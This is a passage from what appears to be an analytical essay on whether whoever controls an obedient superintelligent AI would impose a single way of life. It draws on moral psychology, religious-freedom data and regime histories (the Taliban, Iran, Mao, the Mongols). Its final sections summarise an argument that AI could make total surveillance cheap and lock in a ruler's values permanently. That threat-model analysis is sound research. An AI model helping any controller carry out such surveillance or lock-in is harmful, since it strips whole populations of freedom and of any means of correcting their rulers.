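*Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* (Kosic, Theodorou and Leone, 2025) gives the defenders some support. The Italian research asked 184 people how likely they were to act honestly in five everyday situations, such as damaging a parked car with nobody watching or paying a doctor less in return for no receipt. Among those who saw Italian society as full of corruption and crime, people with stronger binding values gave more honest answers. Among those who saw less wrongdoing, binding values made no difference. A second study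 of 201 people replicated this. The whole model explained only 7% of the variation in the first study, and the answers were about hypothetical behaviour. Still, the results suggest that some people respond to moral decline by holding themselves to a higher standard, which is different from policing their neighbours.

Morris and Stewart cite an American study that is more directly relevant to coercion. In 2014, Isaac Smith and colleagues found that people with strong binding values were more willing to support harsh treatment of outsiders, such as torture, but only if being a moral person was not central to how they saw themselves. This suggests that a strong moral identity may keep loyalty to a group from leading to support for such treatment.

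### Authoritarians and traditionalists

The political psychologist Karen Stenner distinguishes two kinds of people whom both sides of this dispute tend to group together. In *Authoritarianism* (2020), an essay for the British campaign group HOPE not hate, Stenner traces the authoritarian predisposition to a deep need for "oneness and sameness". Authoritarians want to reduce differences of race, belief and behaviour, and accept coercion to do so. Twin studies suggest that about half the variation in this trait is genetic.

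The predisposition can lie dormant for years. Haidt worked with Stenner on this subject, and Stenner and Haidt (2018), in *Authoritarianism Is Not a Momentary Madness*, sum up the theory in a formula:

intolerance of difference = authoritarian predisposition × normative threat

Normative threat is the feeling that leaders no longer deserve respect or that people no longer share the same values. Because the formula multiplies predisposition by normative threat, people with a strong predisposition show little intolerance while they feel that everyone is united. The theory may also explain why a virus did not change Americans' moral foundations, since an illness does not in itself challenge anyone's values.

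Stenner measures the authoritarian predisposition by asking which of two qualities matters more in a child: independence or respect for elders, obedience or self-reliance, consideration or good behaviour, curiosity or good manners. These questions avoid politics, whereas the authoritarianism scale that Morris and Stewart used includes an item about citizens' duty to eliminate the evil that poisons their country. A scale with such items partly measures the intolerance it is supposed to explain.

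About a third of people in the European Union were authoritarian in 2016, by the child-rearing measure. The share was about 29% among people who placed themselves on the left and 37% among those on the right, so a person's political side is a weak guide to whether they are authoritarian. According to Stenner and Haidt, authoritarianism predicts general intolerance around the world better than conservatism, education, income or religiosity does, based on data from the World Values Survey.

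The evidence on threat is more mixed. Stenner's essay uses the votes of 451 white Americans in 2016 as an illustration. Among left-wing authoritarians, 49% of those who felt reassured about the state of the country voted for Donald Trump, against 66% of those who felt normative threat. But the rise was larger among left-wing people who were neither high nor low on authoritarianism, from 28% to 53%, and the same was true on the right. Only people low in authoritarianism did not move towards Trump. The figures fit a milder claim, that threat affects everyone except firm non-authoritarians. Even that is uncertain, because some other studies find that it is people with weak authoritarian tendencies who become more illiberal under threat. Voting for a candidate is also weak evidence of wanting to coerce anybody.

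Stenner distinguishes authoritarians, who dislike variety, from traditionalists, or "status quo conservatives", who dislike change. The two groups often vote together, since slowing change also limits variety, but they disagree when the established order is tolerant. Stenner and Haidt argue that traditionalists support intolerance only where existing institutions and customs are intolerant. Authoritarians, by contrast, will overthrow old institutions if someone promises them greater unity.

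Traditionalist controllers could behave very differently depending on their countries' traditions. One from a country with long-established freedom of worship would probably defend it, while one from a country that has always jailed gay men would probably go on jailing them. Either might hesitate to remake other countries, because abolishing so many local customs would be an enormous change.

An authoritarian controller would see the same variety as the problem. Humanity has no common faith, language or respected authority, so anyone who thought of the whole world as one society would see normative threat everywhere. Such a person might want to replace even their own country's traditions with something more uniform. More hopefully, Stenner's essay suggests that visible signs of unity, such as shared rituals or a common language, can calm authoritarians even when the unity is superficial.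 If so, some authoritarian controllers would settle for a world anthem and a world language, though even those would require some coercion.

A binding score cannot distinguish these two people, since both would praise obedience and respect for elders. Stenner and Haidt also warn that their theory is about followers, and that a leader can appeal to authoritarians without being authoritarian.

### Whether politics comes before morals

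So far, the critics and the defenders have both treated moral foundation scores as fairly stable traits. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) challenge this in *Ideology Justifies Morality* by asking whether people on the right come to value loyalty and authority because their side does.

Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals* describes research using surveys that had questioned the same people more than once, so the researchers could test whether earlier morals predict later politics or the reverse. The samples were over 1,000 Americans from a national election study, over 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online. It reports that political ideology predicted moral foundations two or three times better than moral foundations predicted ideology. Political attitudes were also more stable over time. Hatemi adds that prediction does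 not prove causation, and in their summary the researchers claim only "some evidence" that politics is the better predictor.

The main objection is about measurement. In *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016), Haidt criticized an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which had measured each foundation among Australian twins with only two questions. He compared this to judging whether a mountain has moved from two drawings by an eight-year-old. A noisy measure makes a trait look unstable even if it never changes, and also makes it look like a poor predictor.

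The correlation between two measurements normally cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Haidt estimates an average reliability of .53 for the two-question scales and .71 for the longer version that the researchers used two years later. With those reliabilities, even perfectly stable values would show a correlation of only about .61.

Hatemi and colleagues say they took such problems into account in 2019 and found no sign that poor measurement explained their results. In *What Your Politics Do to Your Morals*, Khazan (2019) reports Haidt's reply that the Australian data were still invalid, and that events such as Trump's election might have changed people's politics without changing their morals. Hatemi defended the Australian questions as the recommended ones at the time. But Haidt agreed that people who already know their party find ways to make their values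 fit it.

In *Moral Leadership in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Kidd and Vitriol (2021) used better scales and surveyed 390 supporters of Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump four times between July and November 2016, asking about their own moral foundations and those of the candidates. Republicans shifted their own morals towards those they saw in Trump, and also shifted their view of his morals towards their own. Democrats changed only their view of Clinton's morals.

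Voters' binding scores in July and late October correlated at .56. The scales had reliabilities of about .8, so the correlation would be about .70 with perfect measurement. This shows that people have fairly lasting moral outlooks, but the outlooks still changed considerably for a period of little more than three months.

Attachment to a group can also raise binding scores among either liberals or conservatives. *Deep Alignment with Country Shrinks the Moral Gap Between Conservatives and Liberals* (Talaifar and Swann, 2019) examined how "fused" Americans were with their country, meaning how deeply they felt at one with it. Conservatives endorsed binding values more than liberals did only among people with weak or moderate fusion.

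Foundation scores are still useful for a forecast, but for a shorter period. A score from ten years before someone took power might reflect the party or movement they belonged to then. If they have since changed sides, the new side may be a better guide than the old score. Any panel study of voters is also limited by the difference between a voter's position and a controller's. Republican voters could adjust their values to fit Trump's, but a controller has no leader above them, and millions of people may adjust their values to fit the controller's.

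The dispute continues. Researchers were due to present *Which Comes First*, a panel study of the 2024 American election, at a conference in April 2026. The study compares ideology and party with four ways of measuring values.

### Would a controller who puts care or equality first impose less?

Worrying about a controller with binding values implies that one with different values would be safer. People who care most about harm and fairness do appear more tolerant on the usual measures. In Morris and Stewart's first study, people felt 0.58 points warmer towards immigrants for each extra point they scored on these values. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues cite other studies in which such people were less prejudiced and less likely to blame victims of crime.

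When Morris and Stewart held social dominance orientation constant, people who scored higher on care and fairness no longer had warmer feelings, and were, if anything, slightly colder to immigrants. The tolerance seems to come more from disliking hierarchy than from care itself. The American left also tends to defend immigrants and Muslims, so a question about fundamentalist churches, landlords or parents who refuse vaccines might get different answers.

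#### Moral conviction

The American psychologist Linda Skitka studies how far people see their position on an issue as a matter of right and wrong, which foundation scores don't measure. Someone may oppose a new tax because it is costly or because it is evil, and only the second is a moral conviction. People experience such convictions as true for everyone, wherever they live, so moral conviction bears directly on how widely they think a rule should apply.

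In 2005 Skitka and two colleagues found that people with strong moral convictions wanted more distance from anyone who disagreed with them, whether as a friend or as the owner of a local shop. In one experiment they also sat further from such a person. Small groups that disagreed about a moralized issue were less friendly and had trouble agreeing even on a fair procedure for settling it. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how extreme, important and certain people's attitudes were. Later work by Skitka's group found that conservatives and liberals moralize different issues, but that conservatives don't generally hold stronger moral convictions than liberals.

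Moral conviction can also weaken respect for authority. In another study by the same group, Americans with strong moral convictions about assisted dying trusted the Supreme Court less to rule on it, while religious people trusted it more. A controller who reveres institutions might therefore accept a constitutional limit that one with strong moral convictions would ignore.

Moral foundation scores are a poor substitute for asking people directly about moral conviction. *Values in Context* (2024) compared the two across four political issues and found that foundation scores predicted which side people took better than whether they saw the issue as a moral one. The study also suggests that the authority foundation partly measures convention, so a person could score high on authority and still regard many of the rules they respect as local conventions.

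These studies measured distance, trust and cooperation, so they show only that conviction makes people less tolerant in small ways, whatever the conviction is about.

#### Obedience and censorship on the left

Obedience looks like a value that only conservatives hold partly because of whom researchers ask people to obey. Jeremy Frimer and two colleagues showed in 2014 that the words "obedience" and "authority" make people think of conservative figures. When they named the authority, conservatives were more favorable than liberals toward obeying a commanding officer and less favorable toward obeying an environmentalist, while the two groups agreed about obeying an office manager. Because the original moral foundations questionnaire includes an item about a commanding officer, a controller who expected total obedience to a climate agency could get a low authority score.

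In 2022, Thomas Costello and colleagues built a measure of left-wing authoritarianism from six samples with 7,258 people. It has three parts: a wish to overthrow and punish those at the top, a view of conservatives and traditional values as immoral, and support for using authorities to censor offensive or right-wing speech. People with high scores had much in common psychologically with right-wing authoritarians but were less dogmatic and less rigid in their thinking. They also more strongly favored a state with strong central control, and the measure correlated strongly with having taken part in political violence. Syed, in *Two concepts of illiberty*, compared both kinds of authoritarian with libertarians in a sample of 155 and likewise concluded that the usual left-right scale hides important overlaps.

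Most people who value equality do not want to punish the rich or censor conservatives, just as most people who value purity do not want to execute converts. On both sides, researchers have to separate the value from the willingness to coerce, so this finding is not about care or equality as such.

#### What each would leave alone

A controller who puts equality first always has a reason to interfere. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that no fixed distribution of wealth can survive free choice. If a million people each pay a little to watch a basketball star, the star ends up rich, and the state must either forbid the payments or keep taking the money back. A controller who tolerated large inequalities would not need to interfere in this way.

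Taxing basketball stars does not make people live alike. The harder cases involve communities that treat their members unequally. A controller devoted to equality might close religious schools that train only boys, or forbid a church to reserve its priesthood for men. A controller devoted to care might ban boxing, alcohol and the circumcision of infants. The circumcision ban would stop observant Jews from following a central practice of their religion. Supporters would say, sometimes rightly, that such laws protect children and women who never agreed to the customs. But the laws would still push many communities towards a single way of life.

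No study gives supporters of every foundation the same power to punish and compares how much they use it. Silver's sentencing questions came nearest, and in the answers each foundation was associated with harsher sentences for offences against it. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that a controller who put care or equality first would probably leave people freer in sex and worship. Whether that controller would impose less overall depends on how strong their convictions were and whether they accepted using force to act on them. The record of revolutionary regimes that promised equality is a reason not to assume that they would.

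### What to look for in a candidate

An assessor would learn most about a possible controller from how that person reacts to differences they find offensive and could act against. A general statement in favour of tolerance is weak evidence, because nearly everyone tolerates what does not bother them. The useful cases depend on the candidate, such as a devout Catholic's view of legal divorce or a committed feminist's view of a religious order that excludes women.

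A candidate who says such a practice is wrong everywhere and should be forbidden is more worrying than one who only has a high purity score. The answers should also come from more than one period, including a time when the candidate's own group felt under attack, because Stenner's theory predicts that an authoritarian may seem ordinary in calm times.

Stenner's child-rearing questions are a sensible addition because they measure a trait that seems more stable than moral foundation scores, and they do not depend on whether the candidate is on the left or the right. But anyone can learn which answers sound tolerant. Past conduct is harder to fake, especially conduct towards subordinates who disagreed and could not easily leave.

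A candidate's reasons for tolerating difference also matter. One who tolerates it because that is the custom of their country may stop if the custom changes, and one who tolerates it for practical reasons, as the Ottomans partly did, may stop once coercion becomes easy. Strong conviction would protect people in one case, when a candidate holds as a moral conviction that people should be allowed to live in ways the candidate thinks wrong, because that reason for tolerance would survive both changes.

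Once these things were known, a binding score would help predict where a controller who was willing to impose a way of life would start. A controller devoted to purity would be more likely to start with sexual conduct than with finance.

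## Moving from ordinary people to rulers

A controller would come from a very small group, perhaps a few dozen people at any time. The most likely candidates are the heads of a few AI companies, the leaders of the countries where those companies work, and the generals or security chiefs who could take the systems from either. Even if a third of humanity put loyalty, authority and purity first, all of these candidates might do so, or none. The fourth claim is that whoever ends up in control is likely to put those values first.

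### Who gets close to that much power

Researchers do not appear to have published moral foundation scores for anyone in these positions. The nearest thing is Kidd and Vitriol's survey, in which voters rated the morals of Trump and Clinton. Politicians do sometimes answer questions about their values. *Government Religion Policy and Religious Freedom in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Fox, Petri and Zellman, 2026) cites a study that compared legislators' religiosity with their views on same-sex marriage in 18 countries. Legislators could presumably answer a moral foundations questionnaire too, but presidents and chief executives would be harder to recruit.

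Without scores, one has to infer leaders' values from how they reach the top, and different routes favour different values. Heads of AI companies tend to be highly educated people from rich cities, like the permissive Philadelphia students, so this route probably favours people who place little weight on purity. Elected leaders need voters, and in a country with many religious nationalists, such as Indonesia, that favours candidates who profess binding values, whether or not they hold them.

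A general who seizes a government or a data centre has disobeyed the people at the top of the chain of command. This is true even though armies seem the route to power most favourable to binding values, because they train people in obedience and loyalty for decades. Most other ways of gaining unchecked control would probably also require overriding a board, a court, a constitution or an ally, which someone who sincerely reveres established authority would find difficult. Seeking power may therefore select for people who want to be obeyed rather than people who respect those above them, but the standard questionnaires do not separate these traits.

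Selection could also change a person's priorities without raising their binding values. The Irish average is 3.10 for binding values and 4.01 for care. Suppose an Irish politician has the average binding score but scores only 2.5 on care, because compassion for rivals is a handicap in a long struggle for office. That politician ranks binding values above care. Such a person may put their own position above any moral value, and would then impose uniformity only where it helped them keep power.

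### What governments already enforce

Governments are a second source of evidence, because the people who run them have already come through some selection of this kind. The evidence is imperfect because rulers need officials and voters to go along with them. A law may therefore reflect what the public wants, and a ruler may adopt a tolerant policy because they could not impose a stricter one.

Pew Research Center scores 198 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on how far officials, laws and policies restrict religion. Its *More Countries Had Elevated Levels of Social Hostilities Involving Religion in 2023* (June 2026) counts 58 countries with high or very high restrictions, up from 40 in 2007. The median score rose from 1.8 to 3.0 over the same period. Pew's *Appendix D* (2026) gives the number of countries where governments took particular measures.

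| Government measure | 2007 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates religious dress or symbols | 21 | 66 |
| Requires religious education in state schools nationwide | 57 | 66 |
| Defers to religious authorities or texts on some legal questions | 47 | 61 |
| Limits conversion from one religion to another | 31 | 45 |
| Bans at least one religious group | 35 | 43 |
| Tried to eliminate a religious group's presence in the country | 16 | 12 |

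Pew Research Center warns that some of these increases may come from changes in coding or in the amount of information available. Several measures can also count a rule made by a single town or province. Still, the table suggests that coercion over religion is common and that all-out attempts to remove a faith are rare. About a third of countries regulate religious dress, while 6% tried to get rid of a whole group.

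The table does not show whether a government enforces religious practice or suppresses it. A country that forces women to wear headscarves and one that forbids schoolgirls to wear them both count as regulating dress. Among the 25 most populous countries, Pew Research Center gives the highest restriction scores to China (9.1), where the ruling party is officially atheist, and Iran (8.7), where clerics rule. France (5.5) scores above Nigeria (4.6). A high score is therefore weak evidence that a ruler values purity or piety.

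It is also a surprisingly poor guide to the population. Pew Research Center has a second index for religious hostility by private people and groups, such as harassment and mob violence, on which China scores 0.1 and Nigeria 9.0. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between government restrictions and social hostilities is only about .31, or about .54 without China. Repression may itself suppress public hostility, so the low correlation does not prove that governments act independently of public feeling. Still, the way Chinese people treat their religious neighbours is very different from the way the Chinese state treats religion.

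Jonathan Fox, a political scientist who directs the Religion and State project at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, codes government policies in more detail. One of the project's scales lists 26 kinds of religious law, including bans on homosexuality, dress codes, blasphemy laws, limits on leaving the majority religion and police forces that only enforce religious rules. In *How common is religious freedom worldwide?*, Fox (2019) found that the governments of all 183 countries studied supported or enforced religion in at least some small way in 2014. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the religious laws counted include limits on abortion and shop closures on holy days, and the wider measure of support includes funding for religious schools.

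Comparing two of Fox's standards is more informative. The first requires a country to score at most 5 out of 108 for discrimination against religious minorities and at most 5 out of 87 for restrictions on religion in general. About 28% of countries meet it. The second adds a limit of 5 on the 26-point scale of religious laws, and exactly the same share of countries meets it. So none of the governments that left worship mostly alone enforced much religious law. But a state that enforces no creed, such as China, can still restrict worship heavily.

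Governments also often change their religion policies. In *A world survey of secular-religious competition*, Fox reports that only 3.7% of countries left these policies unchanged between 1990 and 2014, and that 69.5% strengthened some and weakened others. The project's newer data, which run to 2023, show trends that differ by region. In Western democracies, Fox and Zellman (2025) found a shift from enforcing religious rules to funding religion, along with more discrimination against minorities. In *Government Religion Policy and Religious Freedom in Sub-Saharan Africa 1990 to 2023*, Fox, Haynes and Zellman (2025) found that support for religion and restrictions on it had increased. Such changes depend on elections, courts, successors and rivals, all of which a single controller could do without.

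Rulers' motives vary as much as their policies. Fox and colleagues describe how the governments of Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela have repressed religious figures whom they regard as independent sources of moral authority. Nicaragua has closed religious institutions and expelled clergy. A ruler can do this simply because a bishop has a following, without any view about how people should pray. According to USCIRF (2026), the American government's religious freedom commission, the Malaysian state of Terengganu passed a law in August 2025 to compel Muslim men to attend public Friday prayers. That law regulates piety, and only for members of the faith.

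### Four regimes compared

National scores mix all these motives, so it helps to look closely at a few regimes. The four below held very different beliefs, and one conquered more territory than the other three have ever governed.

| Regime | What it enforced | On whom | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban Afghanistan, since 2021 | Dress, beards, prayer, separation of the sexes, media content | Nearly everyone in the country | A pure Islamic system, free of temptation and disorder |
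| Iran's dress rules, since the early 1980s | Covered hair and modest clothing | All women, including non-Muslims and foreign visitors | Religious duty, public morals, resistance to Western culture |
| Mao's Cultural Revolution, 1966–1976 | One political doctrine, devotion to Mao, an end to religion and old customs | Everyone, including party officials | Class struggle and preventing a return to capitalism |
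| The early Mongol Empire, from 1206 | Submission, taxes and military service | Every people it could reach | Heaven's grant of the right to rule |

#### Afghanistan

The Taliban come closest to a single controller imposing one way of life. Their morality law of August 2024 requires women to cover their faces and conceal their voices outside the home. Men must grow fist-length beards, avoid "Western" haircuts and pray in congregation. The law forbids unrelated men and women to look at each other, and it bans music, neckties, pictures of living beings, the spring festival of Nawroz and friendship with non-Muslims. It defines virtue and vice by the Hanafi school of Sunni law, so the many Afghan Shia must live under another tradition's rules.

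The *Report on the Implementation, Enforcement and Impact of the Law* (2025), by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), covers the law's first months. About 3,300 inspectors could detain people for up to three days, destroy property and choose punishments themselves. Women lost the most, including access to clinics they could not reach without a male guardian. Yet over half of the arbitrary detentions under the law concerned men's appearance, and some of those detained were barbers. Officials first promoted the law in the northern provinces, where they may have expected the most resistance, and told people that every Afghan had to obey the Taliban leader. According to UNAMA, officials want a self-sustaining culture in which people follow the rules without an inspector watching.

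All three binding foundations appear in this programme: purity in the dress rules, authority in the duty to obey the leader, and loyalty in the hostility to outsiders. The stated reasoning is partly preventive. Clark (2025), in *Law, Control, Fear*, traces many of the rules to fear of *fitna*, meaning temptation or disorder that makes sin easier. Women must cover their faces because of this fear, even though the law does not class the face as a part of the body that must be hidden. In the 1990s, the Taliban applied the same reasoning to chess because a chessboard could be used for gambling. This reasoning could justify banning almost any harmless activity, since almost any of them could lead to a sin.

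The Taliban also show how little a group's average opinion may matter. Clark reports that both moderate and hardline views on policing morals circulated within the movement after 2021. Many commanders had tolerated music, trimmed beards and girls' schools during the insurgency. The leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, held to the stricter ideas of the 1990s, and his view won. Clark suggests that the earlier tolerance may have been only a way to keep people's support during the war. A survey of Taliban members in 2021 might have predicted a milder law than the one that followed.

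KabulNow's *Nearly Half of Afghan Men Now Enforcing Taliban Morality Law at Home* (2025) reports a United Nations finding that 44% of Afghan men enforce the law in their own homes, up from 22% a year earlier. Under a 2022 order on women's clothing, which Clark quotes, officials first warn the male guardian of a woman who breaks the rules, then summon him, then jail him for three days. A man who tells his daughter to cover her face may be protecting both of them, so the increase does not show that more men have come to support the law.

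#### Iran

Iran's dress rules are narrower, but they also apply to people who don't share the faith that inspired them. Iranian law recognizes Christians, Jews and Zoroastrians and lets them follow their own rules on marriage and inheritance, much as the Ottomans did, but women of these faiths must still cover their hair in public.

The same country has also enforced the opposite rule. In 1936 Reza Shah, a secular nationalist who wanted a modern, unified nation, banned the veil, and police pulled veils off women in the street. Some devout women stayed indoors for years to avoid the police. The ban was as real an imposition on them as compulsory veiling was on secular women after the revolution, and it came from a ruler who was fighting religious tradition.

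Iran's present rulers have not always enforced as much as they would like. After the mass protests of 2022, parliament passed a much harsher dress law, but in December 2024 the country's top security council held it back, apparently for fear of more unrest. A controller with an obedient AI would be far less restrained by fear of the public.

#### The Cultural Revolution

Mao's campaign went furthest in trying to control what people thought. Student Red Guards attacked the "four olds" (old ideas, culture, customs and habits). They closed temples, churches and mosques and searched homes for religious objects and old books. People studied Mao's quotations, confessed incorrect thoughts at public meetings and performed loyalty rituals before his portrait.

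It is hard to say which moral foundations Mao's regime put first. Mao demanded complete loyalty, and the regime's obsession with contamination by "bourgeois" ideas resembles a concern for purity. But he also attacked traditional authority directly by encouraging the young to rebel against teachers, parents and party officials in the name of equality. Someone who looked only for a controller with conservative values would not have recognized him as a risk.

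#### The Mongols

The early Mongol khans demanded that the world submit to them but largely let people worship as they liked. Genghis Khan and his followers came to believe that Heaven had given him the right to rule, and they treated anyone who denied this as an enemy. But people could live in peace under their rule without sharing the belief. The khans excused Buddhist, Christian, Muslim and Daoist clergy from many taxes and asked for prayers in return.

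This suggests that a ruler can demand strict obedience without demanding that everyone live the same way. Subjects can satisfy a ruler who wants submission by paying taxes and sending soldiers, whatever god they pray to. A ruler who cares about purity makes demands about their bodies and households, and one who cares about doctrine makes demands about what they believe.

Mongol tolerance had limits and depended on the ruler. In 1280 Kublai Khan forbade Muslims to slaughter animals in their own way after some refused meat at his court. Ghazan, who took the throne in Iran in 1295, converted to Islam and ordered the destruction of Buddhist temples, although the dynasty and its army were the same as before.

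### Fanatics and conquerors

A recent essay on ideological fanaticism and the long-term future offers a way to describe the dangerous kind of ruler without relying on moral foundations. It identifies three marks:

1. **Dogmatic certainty.** The fanatic believes that one book, leader or party cannot be wrong, and regards doubt as evil.
2. **A world divided into good and evil.** The fanatic is completely devoted to one side and hates the other.
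3. **Willingness to use any means.** No law, custom or sympathy limits what the fanatic will do to win.

All three traits come in degrees, and the most dangerous people have all of them. The Taliban leadership and Mao fit the definition fairly well, and the Mongols fit it much less well. It also covers people who are fanatical about equality, but excludes a devout person who is content for other communities to keep their own laws. It therefore comes closer than a binding score to measuring who would impose a way of life.

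The essay estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or roughly 6 to 12% of humanity, qualify. It adds about 400 million Muslims, 200 to 250 million Christians, 50 to 400 million extreme nationalists, and 5 to 50 million communists and others on the far left, then allows for overlap. The essay describes these figures as rough approximations, and they depend heavily on which survey questions are used. The figure for Muslims draws on support for executing people who leave Islam, which is a severe test. The American part of the figure for Christians draws on milder questions, such as whether God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of society, a view someone could hold without ever wishing to hurt anyone.

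If a share *p* of people are fanatics, and a fanatic is *r* times as likely as a non-fanatic to become the controller, the chance that the controller is a fanatic is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). Even a perfect estimate of *p* is therefore not enough to calculate this chance without *r*.

| Fanatics' chance of becoming controller, relative to others | If 6% of people are fanatics | If 12% are |
|---|---|---|
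| One-fifth | 1% | 3% |
| Equal | 6% | 12% |
| Five times | 24% | 41% |

The uncertainty about selection matters far more than the uncertainty about how many fanatics there are. Present-day governments give a crude idea of whether fanatics are more or less likely than other people to become rulers. The essay names Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. These three make up about 1.5% of the world's countries and hold about 2% of its people, well below 6 to 12%. They produce only about 0.5% of the world's economic output, so none is a likely place for a superintelligent AI to appear first.

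That is mildly reassuring, but the two counts use different standards, since a survey answer is a much lower bar than a governing ideology. The result also depends on the date. In 1942 the same exercise would have included Germany and the Soviet Union, two of the strongest industrial powers. Fanatics seem more likely to gain power in periods of collapse and humiliation, and nobody knows what sort of period will produce the controller.

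The essay also argues that fanatics build oppressive systems more than such systems produce fanatics. It notes that Hitler, Lenin and Mao had expressed their certainty and acceptance of violence in writing or speeches years before they took power. If this is typical, an assessor could learn a good deal from a candidate's early record. But historians study these men because of what they later did. The essay does not count the young zealots who wrote the same things and then mellowed, and there may have been hundreds of them for each of these men.

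Its historical evidence is a count of deaths from deliberate mass violence since 1800, sorted by regime type and motive. Totalitarian regimes, meaning those that also try to control belief and private life, account for 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30% and democracies for less than 3%. Fanatical actors account for 69% of the deaths and non-fanatical ones for 16%. Totalitarian regimes caused almost 80% of the deaths attributed to fanatics.

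These figures are less independent than they appear. A fanatic is defined partly by willingness to use any means, so people who commit mass killings are more likely to be called fanatics. Totalitarianism is defined partly by complete ideological control, so overlap between the two categories is to be expected. Deaths are also a poor measure of imposed uniformity. Reza Shah's ban on the veil and the Taliban's rules on beards changed millions of lives but would hardly affect a death count.

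One reader of the essay objected that ideology is often not what drives mass violence, and that as many people would be harmed without it. In this view, the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism happened because one side was far stronger than the other. Preventing another ideologue like Hitler would not prevent another conqueror like Genghis Khan, so the remedy is to spread power out. The reply was that a large imbalance of power can be fairly peaceful when the stronger side has liberal values, as with the United States after 1990, and that a conqueror without an ideology is at least open to compromise.

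The objection is strong when applied to conquest and killing, but the Mongol example supports the reply on imposed uniformity. The Mongols had as great a military advantage as any power of their time, and they used it to take land and tribute while leaving temples, mosques and churches open. An imbalance of power lets a ruler impose a way of life, but the ruler must also want to. Any single controller has complete power by definition, so differences in power cannot explain why one controller would impose a way of life and another would not.

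The second part of the same reader's objection is harder to answer. Values can change after someone takes power, and nobody can correct a ruler who no longer needs anyone's consent. Choosing a tolerant controller would protect people only while that person, and whoever came next, stayed tolerant. Iran's Buddhists, for example, had lived under tolerant khans for decades before Ghazan converted.

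## Adding an obedient superintelligent AI

The khans, Mao and the Taliban all had to rule through other people, some of whom shirked, took bribes or ignored violations. A controller with an obedient superintelligent AI would not need to rule through others. Nobody has ever held such power, so there is no direct evidence on the fifth claim, that secure power and an obedient AI would not weaken the wish to impose a way of life. Judging that claim means working out which limits on past rulers, and which of their motives, came from depending on other people.

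### Cheap policing and unneeded subjects

Afghanistan has about 3,300 morality inspectors for more than 40 million people, or fewer than one for every 12,000. They miss most of what happens indoors unless a husband, a father or a neighbour does their work.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider having an AI of about human ability watch each person on Earth all the time. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, some six times the world's economic output. But they cite past declines in the price of computing by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The annual cost would fall to about $2 trillion after one decade at the fastest of those rates, or about $3 trillion after three decades at the slowest.

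A robbery victim can call the police, but when a couple has forbidden sex or a family eats forbidden meat at home, nobody is there to report it. This has made purity rules among the hardest to enforce, so an AI that could see into every home would change their enforcement the most.

The controller would also no longer need officials' consent. *Conflicted on AI Politics*, a short essay, raises the concern that AI will remove the "human inefficiencies and moral objections" that have made totalitarian control hard to maintain. Many Taliban commanders tolerated music for years, and fear of unrest held back a harsher dress law in Iran. With machines inspecting and no prospect of revolt, a controller could enforce every rule exactly as written.

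If an AI did all the work, the ruler would no longer need subjects' labour and taxes, and so would have one less practical reason to be tolerant. The most common reason for exploiting people would also disappear.

Regimes also censor partly because soldiers and officials who lose faith in them may stop obeying. Finnveden and colleagues think that a government whose essential supporters were all loyal AIs would have little need to control ideas, since a discontented population could not threaten it. A ruler who had closed churches because bishops had a following could then safely reopen them, but one who thinks heresy is wrong in itself would still want to suppress it and would find that much easier. Secure power should therefore reduce the uniformity that rulers impose to stay in power and increase the uniformity that they value for its own sake. This makes the controller's own values more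 important than those of any past ruler.

People who could not change a regime have often left it. Many of the Jews whom Spain expelled in 1492 settled in the Ottoman Empire. If one controller ruled the world, there would be no other country to go to. Leaving for space might not be possible either. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant government to stop unauthorized settlers, because they could eventually build a rival power. But a controller who believed in separate communities could use an obedient superintelligent AI to guarantee that anyone may move between them or live outside them all, a guarantee the Ottomans never made.

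### Rules that outlast their author

Ghazan could reverse his predecessors' tolerance because a new khan did not have to keep earlier khans' policies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could prevent such reversals for millions of years. This would be lock-in, in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time.

Their argument starts with how a founder's values are recorded. A written creed leaves gaps, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An AI could store a founder's values in far more detail, perhaps in a working copy of the founder's mind, and later officials could consult it about new cases. Reverence for a particular religion is one of their examples of a value that could last this way.

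Copying errors need not build up either. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong. If we take the majority digit from three independent copies, the chance that it is wrong is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million.

The AIs that apply the rules would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their values. An institution could guard against this by regularly resetting them to a tested state, having fresh copies of the original judge hard cases, or having many copies vote. If some argument still tended to change the AIs' minds, the institution could keep them from encountering it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technological progress. Most governments would consider that a terrible loss, but a controller whose creed already forbids doubt might not.

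Finnveden and colleagues then list what has ended past regimes, including foreign enemies, the deaths of leaders and rebellion. A world government with a loyal AI army would have no foreign enemies and no mutinous soldiers, and its AIs would not age. Removing old age alone might not prolong a regime much, as they cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing.

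This is an argument that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. It assumes that developers will learn to reliably give AIs the goals they choose, which they cannot yet do. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that almost nobody may want to set up an institution whose goals they could not change later. A controller might instead prefer rules that only they could change. Those rules would last as long as the controller lived and kept the same opinion, and better medicine could let the controller live for a very long time.

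Lock-in could happen gradually. A government could secure itself for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and decide along the way what to make permanent. A tolerant controller worried about a successor like Ghazan could use the same methods to protect people, by locking in freedom of worship and the right to leave.

### Whether secure power would improve the controller

In August 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. A shorter companion post set out his debate with a pseudonymous opponent.

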